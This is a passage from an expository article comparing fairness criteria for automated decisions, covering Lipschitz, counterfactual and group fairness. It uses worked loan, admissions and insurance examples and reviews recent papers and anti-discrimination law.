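| Lipschitz fairness | Counterfactual fairness | X ≥ 4, by income | The metric puts each person at distance 0 from herself in the other group |
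| Counterfactual fairness | Lipschitz fairness | U ≥ 3, by income | People with different background variables are always at least 1 apart |
| Lipschitz fairness | Equal opportunity | X ≥ 5, by income | The repayers in both groups have the same distribution over the metric |
| Equal opportunity | Lipschitz fairness | The surname rule | Everyone is at least 1 apart, so the metric requires nothing |
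| Counterfactual fairness | Equal opportunity | U ≥ 4 | The repayers in both groups have the same mix of background variables |
| Equal opportunity | Counterfactual fairness | X ≥ 4 | The rule uses nothing that group membership affects |

When a condition nearly holds, the violation is often small. Dwork and colleagues' earthmover theorem, applied to the repayers alone, limits the gap in true positive rates between groups under any Lipschitz rule. All the repayers in group 0 have an income of 4, while half of those in group 1 have an income of 5. The earthmover distance between these income distributions is 0.5, so the gap cannot exceed 50 percentage points, which is the gap under the rule X ≥ 5.

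Equalized odds conflicts with counterfactual fairness much more sharply than equal opportunity does. A group's approval rate is

false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Effort has the same distribution in both groups, so a rule based on effort approves the same share of each. If the error rates are also equal across groups, the formula must give the same approval rate for base rates of 25% and 50%. That happens only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, so repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan. Equal opportunity allows the false positive rates to differ between groups. Under the rule U ≥ 3, they are 33% in group 0 and 0% in group 1.

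Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, put several criteria into a common form, in which a rule is fair if its results stay stable when a certain feature of the population changes. Lipschitz fairness requires stability when each applicant moves a short distance in the metric. Demographic parity requires it when the proportions of the two groups among applicants change, and equal opportunity requires it when their proportions among repayers change.

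Under the rule X ≥ 4, the bank approves 25% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. If group 1 grew from half of the applicants to nine-tenths, the overall approval rate would rise from 37.5% to 47.5%. The approval rate among repayers would stay at 100% whatever their mix. The overall approval rate changes linearly with group 1's share of applicants, and the slope is the gap between the two groups' approval rates. Demographic parity makes this gap zero, so a bank that meets it will keep the same approval rate in a new region with a different mix of groups, provided that the people within each group are like those it already serves.

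A rule can be stable under one change and not another, so the criteria are not equivalent even when put in a common form. But the common form suggests a way to connect Lipschitz fairness with counterfactual fairness, which Taturyan and colleagues' three main results do not cover. Replacing an applicant with her counterfactual self can move her in the metric. If nobody moves farther than a distance ρ, a Lipschitz rule cannot change anyone's chance by more than ρ. With the effort metric, ρ is 0 and the rule is counterfactually fair. The limit is useless with the income metric, where ρ is 1, because no chance can change by more than 1 under any rule.

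### What makes a criterion individual?

Equal opportunity cannot guarantee Lipschitz or counterfactual fairness, the two individual criteria, because it constrains only averages. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, formalize this difference. They call a criterion individual if a limited number of people and the decisions about them are always enough to prove a violation, no matter how many other people are added to the data.

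Two people are enough to show a violation of Lipschitz fairness. Suppose the bank uses the rule U ≥ 3 and the metric compares incomes. An applicant in group 1 with an income of 3 can show a violation by pointing to someone in group 0 who has the same income and got a loan. No other applicant's file could change that. Two people are also enough to show a violation of the requirement, proposed by Joseph and colleagues, that a less qualified applicant never be favoured over a more qualified one.

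The rule U ≥ 4 violates equal opportunity because the bank approves all the repayers in group 0 but only half of those in group 1. If group 0 had another 100 repayers and the bank refused them all, it would be approving 50% of repayers in both groups. The violation would be gone, although nothing would have changed for the original applicants. A refused repayer can only prove that the bank misjudged her. Ben-David and colleagues make the same point about a rejected university applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. Her success shows that the university made a mistake, but a friend who got in with lower grades would be better evidence of unfairness.

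Ben-David and colleagues do not classify counterfactual fairness, and it fits their definition poorly. They require a verdict on a rule's fairness to depend only on how the rule treats people who occur in the population, whereas counterfactual fairness also depends on how it would treat people who don't. In the example, two files and the causal model are enough to prove a violation, because every applicant has a real counterpart in the other group with the same effort. In other data, the counterfactual applicant may not resemble anyone in the population.

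They also argue that an individual criterion should identify who is mistreated. Lipschitz fairness doesn't, because a violation only shows that two people were treated too differently. If a bank approves one of 100 nearly identical applicants, the other 99 have a complaint, but the easiest way to satisfy the criterion is to refuse the approved applicant too, which takes a loan from one person and helps nobody.

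If a criterion identifies which people are mistreated, we can count them by group. The rule X ≥ 4 mistreats a quarter of group 0 and nobody in group 1 when judged by effort. The rule U ≥ 3 mistreats a quarter of group 1 and nobody in group 0 when judged by income. Counting this way can reveal a pattern of harm to one group and still identify the people harmed, but which group appears to be harmed can depend on the choice of metric.

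### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Both counterfactually fair rules in the example approve equal shares of the two groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove that this must happen whenever the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. If all 400 people in group 0 were moved into group 1 with their effort unchanged, counterfactual fairness implies that each would keep the same chance of a loan, so the group's approval rate wouldn't change. But they would then have the same incomes and efforts as the 400 people already in group 1, so the two groups' approval rates must have been equal before the move.

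The proof needs the assumption about the background variables. Suppose group 1 had 50 people at each of the two lower effort levels and 150 at each of the two higher ones. The rule U ≥ 3 would still be counterfactually fair, but it would approve 75% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. Silva adds that the result does not hold for path-specific versions of the criterion. If people considered the effect of group membership on income fair, the rule X ≥ 4 would be acceptable, and it approves twice as many people in group 1 as in group 0.

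Within these limits, auditors can use the theorem to test a rule without knowing the causal model's equations. If the background variables are independent of group membership and every effect of the group counts as unfair, unequal approval rates prove that the rule is not counterfactually fair.

A rule can approve both groups at equal rates without being counterfactually fair. Suppose the bank approves people with effort 3 or 4 in group 0, and people with effort 1 or 2 in group 1. This rule approves half of each group, but all 800 applicants would have received the opposite decision had they been in the other group.

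Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless state in a second theorem that any rule with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They treat the rule's output as the background variable. For the reversed rule, each applicant would have a background variable with the value "approved" or "refused", which would stay the same if her group changed, and the modified rule would return that value. Parity guarantees that this variable is independent of group membership, as their definition of a causal model requires.

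The proof is valid, but it shows only that one can invent a causal model under which the rule is fair. In the model that actually produced the incomes, effort is what stays the same, and the reversed rule is as unfair as it could be. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their causal model is trivial. They also cite the earlier result, from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once a causal model is specified. Silva objects that they confuse a mathematical construct with a real cause.

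Silva's own counterexample uses a much more reasonable rule, which scores each person by how many standard deviations she is above or below her group's average. If the original scores are normally distributed in each group, the standardized scores have the same distribution in both, so the rule satisfies parity. But like the predictor X − A in the earlier example with two error terms, it is counterfactually fair only if the correlation ρ between those terms is 1, and no experiment can determine whether ρ is 1.

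Generali Lince and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity within each level of the background variable, under three assumptions: the background variable is independent of the group, it can be recovered exactly from a person's features and group, and the person's luck is drawn again in the counterfactual. The reversed rule fails this stricter form of parity because, among people with an effort of 4, it approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

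The assumption about luck also matters. Suppose that at every effort level, half the people in each group have early surnames, and the bank approves people with early surnames in group 0 and late surnames in group 1. It then approves 50% of each group at every level. The rule is fair if surnames count as luck and the counterfactual draws a new one. But under Kusner and colleagues' original definition, people would keep their surnames when they change groups, so everyone would get the opposite decision.

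### The six-algorithm experiment

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six methods on the law school data, with students in four groups by race and sex. Three were their versions of Kusner and colleagues' three levels. Two were simple corrections that give each student the grade whose standing in the whole population matches her standing within her group. One of these assumes that grades are normally distributed, and the other uses percentiles. The sixth was an ordinary regression with all the variables.

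| Method | Probability of group differences this large by chance | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everything | Below 0.001 | 0.881 |
| "Level 1" (race and sex left out) | Below 0.001 | 0.933 |
| Level 2 (estimated knowledge) | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 (error terms) | Below 0.001 | 0.908 |
| Standing within group, normal distribution | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Standing within group, percentiles | 0.998 | 0.921 |

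The two simple corrections and level 2 all came close to parity, but the simple corrections had smaller errors, which is a good reason to prefer them for someone who only wants parity. Silva points out that the version of level 1 tested was fairness through unawareness. Its failure therefore does not count against the original method, which uses only features that race and sex do not affect.

Level 3 should have produced parity if its causal model were right. The model assumes that its error terms for LSAT scores are independent of race and sex, but they clearly differed between the groups. This is evidence against the causal model, and so against any claim that predictions based on it are counterfactually fair.

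Rosenblatt and Witter then compared how the methods ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The two simple corrections kept the order from the ordinary regression, as designed, while the three levels changed it a great deal. They were surprised that level 2 disagreed with the simple corrections, since level 2 and both corrections satisfy parity. But if parity leaves open how to treat individuals within a group, methods that satisfy it can rank those individuals differently, and the experiment is evidence against the claim in their paper's title.

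They suggest that a fair method should keep the order within each group, because people would find such a method easier to trust. Silva replies that the methods use different information, and that the law school data predict grades too poorly for the methods' rankings to agree. Silva also compared an ordinary regression's ranking of the students with the ranking by their actual first-year grades, and those matched badly too. If the regression ranks students poorly, there is little to gain from preserving its order.

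### Causal settings that link the criteria

A counterfactually fair rule can satisfy group criteria other than demographic parity. Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the criterion it satisfies depends on how the data came to differ between groups. They consider cases where group membership does not affect the true outcome and is correlated with the recorded outcome only because of distortion in the data.

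Suppose that each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default. A counterfactually fair rule approves 80 of the repayers and 20 of the defaulters in each. The bank's data on group 0 are complete and correct, but its data on group 1 have one of three defects:

| Data | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approved people who repay | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
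| Group 0 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% | |
| Group 1, with 20 defaulters recorded as repayers | 50% | 70% | 20% | 84% | Demographic parity |
| Group 1, with half the defaulters missing | 60% | 80% | 20% | 89% | Equalized odds |
| Group 1, with half the people the rule would refuse missing | 67% | 89% | 33% | 80% | Calibration |

The first defect is measurement error, which could arise if clerks were lenient with one group's late payments. An auditor testing for equal opportunity would then find a gap of ten percentage points and wrongly judge the rule unfair. When people are missing from the data because of their outcomes, the error rates stay the same, so equalized odds is the right test. When they are missing because of their features, people with the same prediction still repay equally often in both groups, which is what calibration requires of yes-or-no decisions.

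Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult income data by simulating a protected attribute and adding each kind of distortion. Their counterfactually fair predictor averages the predictions an ordinary model would make for the same person in each group. Across these settings, its gap on the matching criterion was at most 0.4 percentage points, while its gaps on the other two ranged from 8 to 82 points. The experiment confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but it cannot show how often real data meet them.

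The main theorem is that, in the right setting, a rule is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets the matching group criterion. To get from the group criterion to counterfactual fairness, Anthis and Veitch make the demanding assumption that no causal effects happen to cancel out. This is plausible for effects that arise naturally. But a bank that trains a model to satisfy parity is deliberately looking for effects that cancel, and it could end up with something like the reversed rule. So it is safer to use the matching criterion to detect violations of counterfactual fairness than to enforce it to build a counterfactually fair model.

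The 800 applicants also fall outside all three settings, because group membership really affects who repays. For them, a counterfactually fair rule always satisfies demographic parity but may or may not satisfy equal opportunity, as the rules U ≥ 3 and U ≥ 4 show.

### Do conflicts come from different beliefs about the world?

A designer who uses these results has to decide whether a difference between groups is real or a distortion in the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that differing beliefs about this explain much of the disagreement between fairness criteria. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, which nobody can observe directly, from the measured features. For example, a college might care about determination but have only questionnaire results about it.

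"On the (im)possibility of fairness" describes two beliefs about how people's true qualities relate to their measured features. "What you see is what you get" means that the measured distances between people are close to the true ones. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. It can also express a decision to treat the groups as equal because their differences come from circumstances outside people's control.

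The 800 applicants fit either belief, depending on what the bank thinks should decide a loan. If effort should decide it, the groups are equal and income is misleading, because it preserves the distances within each group but moves the groups one unit apart. Friedler and colleagues call this kind of distortion structural bias. If the means to repay should decide it, income measures the right thing and the groups are not equal.

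Each belief supports a different kind of rule. If what you see is what you get, a rule that treats people with similar features alike also treats truly similar people alike, and the errors add up. For example, if two people are truly 0.1 apart, and the measurements and the rule each change that distance by at most 0.05, their treatment differs by at most 0.2. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar results does not discriminate. But if a bank enforces parity on groups that truly differ, it discriminates against the better-qualified group, whose members get worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group.

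Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, concludes that the two do not conflict in principle. If a disadvantaged group scores 100 points lower on the SAT because of unjust obstacles, a college can treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from other applicants, or it can require demographic parity. If the difference comes from people's own choices, the college can compare raw scores or require calibration. Binns argues that a conflict appears only when someone bases the individual criterion on one of these explanations for the difference and the group criterion on the other.

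The example fits this pattern. Rules based on effort satisfy demographic parity, and the income rule X ≥ 4 is perfectly calibrated. Friedler and colleagues nevertheless seem to disagree with Binns about the broader point, because their later article, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2021), says group and individual notions of fairness have fundamentally different goals.

Binns is right that the conflict between income similarity and counterfactual fairness depends on whether group 1's extra income should count, and that it disappears among people who agree on the answer. Evidence can help people agree. In one of Binns's examples, a bank discovers that women had lower recorded repayment rates partly because its clerks gave men more time to pay. But a bank may also find that a difference has both unjust and acceptable causes. It could then adjust the metric by part of the difference, which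 would match neither demographic parity nor calibration.

Agreement also doesn't make the individual and group criteria interchangeable. Suppose everyone accepts that only effort should count and that both groups work equally hard. On Binns's view, the bank could then choose either the effort metric or demographic parity. But the effort metric forbids the reversed rule, which satisfies parity while refusing the hardest-working people in group 1. Dwork and colleagues introduced their criterion because of cases like this, which can arise even when everyone agrees about the groups.

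Other conflicts are mathematical and don't depend on what anyone believes about effort. With base rates of 25% and 50%, no useful rule can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Predicting repayment from effort alone would make the bank's decisions counterfactually fair, and people who think the difference in repayment is unjust may want it to do that. But the 100 people in group 0 with an effort of 3 would still default if the bank lent to them.

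Silva discusses a similar case, in which a business owner is more likely to fail because the local community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A counterfactually fair prediction would disregard this disadvantage, but the owner would still face it and could struggle with debt. Silva suggests that society should share the cost of such failures, for instance through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks. Without such help, a bank must either refuse people because of a disadvantage they did not cause or give them loans it expects them to be unable to repay.

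## What do the criteria cost when they are applied?

Enforcing a fairness criterion usually makes predictions less accurate, and it changes who gets loans, college places or cheap insurance. In the credit score study, equal opportunity cost the lender about 7% of its maximum profit, but a lender with different scores could lose more or less. For counterfactual fairness, researchers can calculate the smallest loss any method could achieve.

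### The smallest loss under counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive this minimum by assuming that the background variables U are independent of the protected attribute A and that a person's features and group determine her U exactly. A counterfactually fair prediction can then depend only on U, so it must be the same for a person and her counterfactual self.

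In the car insurance example where red cars cost more to repair, a driver's claims were 140U + 60A, and the fair price with equal groups was 140U + 30. This price has the smallest squared error of any fair price because, at each level of aggressiveness U, it is the average of the two groups' costs, weighted by their shares of all drivers. It is still off by $30 for every driver, so its average squared error is 900, compared with 0 for a price of 140U + 60A.

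In general, if group 1 makes up a share p of the population, the smallest possible increase in average squared error is

p(1 − p) × average over U of (expected Y in group 1 − expected Y in group 0)²

The loss is zero if group membership has no effect on Y among people with the same U. This was true in the first version of the example, where race affected the car's colour but not the claims.

The groups' sizes also determine how much each group gains or loses. If group 1 contained 10% of drivers, the fair price would be 140U + 6. Drivers in group 1 would pay $54 less than their claims, and drivers in group 0 would pay $6 more.

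For yes-or-no outcomes, the minimum loss depends on how much knowing a person's group helps predict her outcome once U is known. Among the 800 loan applicants in the earlier example, group membership matters only at an effort of 3, where people in group 1 repay and people in group 0 default. The best fair score gives all 200 applicants at that effort a 50% chance of repaying. Whatever the bank decides, it will be wrong about half of them on average, so no counterfactually fair rule can be more than 87.5% accurate.

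Zhou and colleagues turn the result into a method. An insurer with an accurate model runs it twice for each driver, once on her actual file and once on an estimate of the file she would have had in the other group. It then averages the two predictions, weighted by the groups' population shares. If the estimated files are correct, the average is counterfactually fair even if the original model is inaccurate. If the original model is also the best possible one, no counterfactually fair model can be more accurate than the average.

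In theory, this gives the same answer as the best prediction from U alone, which Kusner and colleagues had already proposed, but it lets the insurer keep its existing model. In simulations with known counterfactuals, the averaging method also had lower errors than predicting from U. Since the two methods should give the same prediction in theory, the difference must come from how well each learned from limited data.

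Zhou and colleagues also simulated law students from a model fitted to real law school data, with gender as the protected attribute. They knew each student's counterfactual but hid it from the methods. A version of their method that also trained on estimated counterfactual students was fairer and more accurate than two older methods. An unconstrained model was the most accurate and the least fair. In another simulation, the researchers added a small constant error to every counterfactual, and the older methods were fairer than the averaging method but less accurate.

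A designer can also remove only part of the unfairness by mixing the fair prediction with the unconstrained one. In the repair example with equal groups, an even mix gives a price of 140U + 30A + 15. A driver in group 1 then pays $30 more than she would have in group 0, instead of $60 more, and the average squared error is 225. Removing half of the unfairness adds only a quarter of the error that removing all of it would add, so the error rises fastest as the prediction approaches exact fairness.

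### When everyone would prefer another policy

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* finds that exact fairness can require much greater sacrifices when people's counterfactual features are uncertain. Its main example is a college that can admit half of its applicants and sees only their race and test score. Everyone with a say in admissions wants more graduates, but they differ in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from a disadvantaged group.

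A policy is Pareto dominated if another policy that fits the number of places is at least as good in everyone's view and better in someone's. It is strongly dominated if there is another policy that everyone prefers.

A policy is dominated unless it admits the applicants in each group who are most likely to graduate. If it doesn't, the college could replace an admitted applicant with a rejected one from the same group who has a better chance of graduating. The swap would produce more graduates without changing the number of students from each group, so everyone would prefer it.

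The college therefore needs a cut-off for each group, which means two cut-offs if there are two groups. Filling all the places and equalizing the true positive rates determines both cut-offs. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which these cut-offs would produce only by coincidence, and a tiny change in the pool of applicants would make the rates unequal again. The main theorem generalizes this argument. For almost every possible distribution of applicants, every policy that meets certain criteria is strongly dominated. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions are as rare as getting exactly 0.5 when drawing a random number between 0 and 1.

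| Criterion | What it requires of the college | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant would have had the same chance of admission if her race had been different | Yes |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but only for the effects of race along unfair routes | Yes |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and among people who would not | Yes |
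| Principal fairness | Equal admission rates across groups among people who would have the same outcome if admitted and the same outcome if rejected | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | Yes, by a corollary |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share of each group would have graduated if admitted | Only in special cases |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | No |

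Equal opportunity is an exception because the college can use two cut-offs to satisfy it and still fill its places. A policy that satisfies it can still be dominated, for instance if it admits fewer disadvantaged students than a policy that only maximizes the number of graduates.

The theorem does not cover Lipschitz fairness either, but Lipschitz rules often fail the same swap test because they cannot have sharp cut-offs between similar people. In the earlier example with three loan applicants, the bank's best Lipschitz rule had approval probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and a payoff of 0.46. Approving the best applicant with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0 would produce the same number of loans on average but raise the payoff to 0.7.

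### Why exact fairness can require a lottery

The paper tests the criteria on 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them from a disadvantaged group that has fewer educational opportunities on average. These opportunities improve academic preparation and test scores, and better-prepared students are more likely to graduate. For every causal criterion tested, the best policy that met it was strongly dominated.

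Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result. It required the college to admit applicants by lottery, each with a 50% chance, whatever their test scores. The simulation's equations imply that about 62% of the students admitted would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, about 77% would graduate, and the disadvantaged group would get just as many places. Path-specific fairness also required the lottery, even though it counted only one route as unfair, from race through educational opportunities to the test score.

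Counterfactual fairness can force a college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test scores. Take the applicant with the highest chance under some counterfactually fair policy. If her race had been different, she could have had any test score, each with some probability. Her chance must therefore equal a weighted average of the chances of people in the other group across all scores. Since none of those chances can be higher than hers, they must all equal hers. Applying the same argument to someone in the other group shows that everyone in her own group must have that chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

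The argument fails if a change of race would move every applicant's score by the same amount. Two cut-offs that differ by that amount would then be counterfactually fair. This is the case where the correlation ρ is 1 in the earlier example with two error terms. If ρ is slightly below 1, the two cut-offs are almost fair, but only a lottery is exactly fair. Since no experiment can determine ρ, a college cannot find out whether it can use test scores and still be exactly counterfactually fair. This seems a good reason to require only approximate fairness.

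The main theorem has a similar exception. It does not apply to the additive models that Kusner and colleagues used at level 3, because it assumes that an applicant's counterfactual prospects remain uncertain even when her actual prospects are known. Zhou and colleagues assume that the counterfactual is certain, which is why they find a limited loss instead of a lottery.

Another objection is that the theorem considers only people who care about graduates and diversity. Someone might think that a college wrongs an applicant if her race lowers her chance of admission, and accept fewer graduates to prevent this. The theorem does not refute this view, but it shows what a college would give up by acting on it. The policy that everyone else prefers may also use a lower cut-off for one race, so a rejected applicant could point to someone less likely to graduate who got in. But the objection does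 little to defend the lottery, which gives the disadvantaged group no more places than admitting the top half of each group would, and fewer graduates.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* recommends dropping the constraint and choosing the policy with the best expected consequences, including its effect on diversity. The college would have to estimate those consequences and find out how much people value diversity, and the paper acknowledges that both are hard.

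### Four goals in one insurance premium

The college example is a simulation, so it cannot show how large these conflicts are in practice. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, measured accuracy and three kinds of fairness on 100,000 real motor liability policies, with gender as the protected attribute. They predicted the cost of each driver's claims for material damage and used these measures:

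- Accuracy is the root-mean-square error of the predicted claims.
- Group fairness is women's average premium divided by men's. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity in average premiums, so this measure says nothing about equal opportunity.
- Individual fairness compares each driver with the most similar other driver. It divides the difference between their premiums by the distance between them, and reports the level that only 5% of drivers exceed.
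- Counterfactual fairness is the median difference between women's and men's premiums within groups of similar drivers.

The last measure keeps the drivers' other features fixed, so it misses any effect gender has through those features. It is closer to the cruder test of switching the gender recorded in the file than to Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness.

These are the results for models built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees:

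| Model | Error | Women's premium ÷ men's | Individual measure (lower is fairer) | Women's premium − similar men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 459.1 | 0.74 | 1,398 | −20.0 |
| Leaves gender out | 462.4 | 0.89 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Removes the features' correlation with gender | 465.8 | 0.95 | 1,391 | −6.2 |
| Averages the prices for a woman and a man with the same features | 461.3 | 0.88 | 1,363 | 1.3 |
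| Adjusts premiums so that both genders have the same distribution | 461.3 | 0.89 | 1,368 | 4.8 |
| Averages each driver's claims with estimated claims for the other gender | 462.9 | 0.89 | 1,316 | 0.1 |
| Combined model | 462.7 | 0.94 | 1,272 | −1.0 |

None of the fairer models raised the error by more than 1.5%. Most of the error comes from accidents that no model could predict, so even a large change in premiums hardly affects it. For example, the model with uncorrelated features raised women's average premium to 95% of men's, from 74% under the model that uses gender.

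Two of the models show the conflicts between the criteria most clearly. One averages each driver's claims with an estimate for the other gender. It almost eliminated the difference between similar women and men, but women still paid 11% less on average. The other removes the features' correlation with gender. It halved this gap, but made the individual measure 6% worse and left women paying about 6 currency units less than similar men.

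The combined model uses a neural network to mix these two models' premiums. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies the network's weights and keeps the versions that no other version beats on all four measures. To choose among these versions, Boonen and colleagues gave weights of 30% each to accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness, and 10% to counterfactual fairness. The chosen model had the best result for individual fairness and came close to the best for group fairness, so at least some of the conflict between the two original models was avoidable. A regulator who cared most about counterfactual fairness would need different weights and might get a different model.

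Averages also don't show which drivers pay more. In these data, under fairer pricing, low-risk young women often paid more than their expected claims while young men paid less. In a second data set of 17,001 policies, the main effect was that younger drivers subsidized older ones of the same gender. Such shifts matter even to an insurer concerned only with profit, because drivers can switch companies. Compared with premiums from a model that left gender out, those from fair models built with XGBoost tended to be lowest for higher-risk drivers.

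### How far does group fairness worsen individual fairness?

The insurance results fit a wider pattern in which improving either group or individual fairness can harm the other but doesn't have to. Mukherjee and colleagues' method, for instance, improved both on the Adult data. Benítez-Peña and colleagues review methods that handle both and report that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible under common conditions, except in trivial cases. They also cite work suggesting that some trade-offs come from biased data rather than mathematics.

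Results from different studies are hard to combine, partly because researchers measure individual fairness in different ways. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, compute the Lipschitz ratio for every pair of people. This ratio is the difference between the two people's predictions divided by the distance between them. They report the value that only 1% of pairs exceed. This makes the measure more stable, but with 10,000 applicants it ignores the worst 500,000 pairs. Boonen and colleagues look only at each driver's nearest neighbour and ignore the worst 5%.

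Both studies calculate distances from the recorded features, without asking anyone which differences matter. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues chose straight-line distance for simplicity, and they note that a suitable choice generally requires deep knowledge of the application. Straight-line distance also depends on the units. If income is the only feature, recording it in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes the measured ratio 1,000 times smaller without changing anyone's prediction. A model that failed the Lipschitz condition could then pass it easily.

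The evidence also comes from few data sets. Most of the methods in Benítez-Peña and colleagues' review were tested on the same three: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Little is known about how much computation the methods need, though the review lists one that takes 30 to 45 minutes on the Adult data and another that can take several hours. Only one of the reviewed studies systematically compared fairness, accuracy and computing requirements.

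### Which losses come from the criterion itself?

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so better data can reduce the accuracy lost by enforcing them. But if group membership affects the outcome, counterfactual fairness would force even an insurer that could predict every claim to charge some drivers the wrong amount. In the repair example, these wrong charges account for the whole squared error of 900.

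A wrong causal model adds to that loss. The accurate formula in the repair example is 70X − 150A, where X is the redness of the car. If the insurer's estimate of how red a driver's car would have been in the other group is off by up to 0.1, its prediction for her counterfactual self is off by up to $7. Zhou and colleagues prove limits on the effects of such errors. In this example, the limits imply that a driver's price differs by at most $7 from what it would have been in the other group, and that the average squared error rises by at most 222. Better causal knowledge could remove this increase, but not the original loss of 900. The limits help only if the insurer knows how wrong its counterfactuals could be, and it may not be able to learn this from the data.

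The metric plays the same role in Lipschitz fairness. In the example with three loan applicants, the criterion itself lowered the bank's payoff from 1 to 0.46, and an underestimated distance lowered it further, to 0.1.

A biased label can make accuracy appear to fall when it has not. In the policing example, 200 of 2,000 people broke the law, but the police arrested only 80 of them. If arrests were used as the label, a program that identified all 200 lawbreakers would be marked wrong on 120 people and score 94%, while a program that reproduced the arrests would score 100%. Measured against who broke the law, the first program would score 100% and the second 94%.

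A small loss can also mean that a method has left much of the unfairness in place, as happened when Generali Lince and colleagues estimated the unobserved variable with a neural network.

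## What do the law and the available data allow?

The law may forbid a bank to use a fairness rule it can afford, or the bank may lack the records to check whether the rule works. Both problems usually involve the protected attribute A. Group-specific thresholds and most counterfactually fair models use A to make decisions, and the bank cannot measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each.

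### Two kinds of unlawful discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, such as an employer refusing to hire women, from disparate impact, which arises when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), where the employer required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests without showing that either predicted job performance.

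A disparate-impact case in employment has three steps. First, the worker shows that a practice falls more heavily on one group. The employer can then answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm (National Women's Law Center, 2026).

With software, the alternative may be a better target for it to predict. Carey and Wu describe a US health tool, applied to about 200 million people a year, that used expected health-care costs to measure how sick patients were. Black patients face more barriers to care and so spend less. They made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without this bias. A worker who found a similar fault in a hiring tool could propose the corrected target as the alternative.

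European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on grounds of race or ethnic origin, than another person in a comparable situation. It does not require bad intent, and a company can justify it only under narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, and a company can justify it if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

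None of the fairness criteria matches these concepts exactly:

| Criterion | Nearest legal idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The ban on disparate treatment or direct discrimination | Choosing a proxy on purpose also breaks the ban |
| Demographic parity | The first step of a disparate-impact case | A good enough reason excuses the gap |
| Equal opportunity | The same step, when a court compares only qualified people | Courts look at qualifications people already have, not at whether they later succeed |
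| Lipschitz fairness | The duty to treat people in comparable situations alike | The law covers only differences linked to a protected attribute |
| Counterfactual fairness | The question whether a person's group made the difference | Courts usually keep the person's other features fixed |

For example, a bank that approves one of two identical applicants from the same group violates Lipschitz fairness but probably no anti-discrimination law.

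### Who is the right comparator?

In discrimination cases, courts compare the victim with another person, called a comparator. Often no suitable person exists, so the court has to imagine one. In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel (1996), a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had stayed the same. This comparator differs from the victim only in the protected attribute. In the earlier loan example, the applicant in group 1 had savings of 6, so her comparator in group 0 would also have savings of 6. A bank that looks only at savings would refuse them both, so she would have no claim of disparate treatment.

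Counterfactual fairness compares the applicant with herself as she would have been in a different group, including any differences that group membership would have caused. In group 0, she would have had savings of 8, and the bank would have approved her.

Courts occasionally make this adjustment too. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. Comparing him with a woman below pension age would have shown no difference in treatment, because she would also have had to pay. The House of Lords instead compared him with a woman of 61, who would have swum free because her sex gave her a lower pension age, and ruled in his favour.

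The adjustment was easy in that case because a statute fixed exactly how sex affected pension age. To adjust an applicant's savings for her race, a court would need a causal model of her whole life, which would be hard to choose. The adjusted comparator therefore seems most useful in court when the link between the attribute and the feature is beyond dispute.

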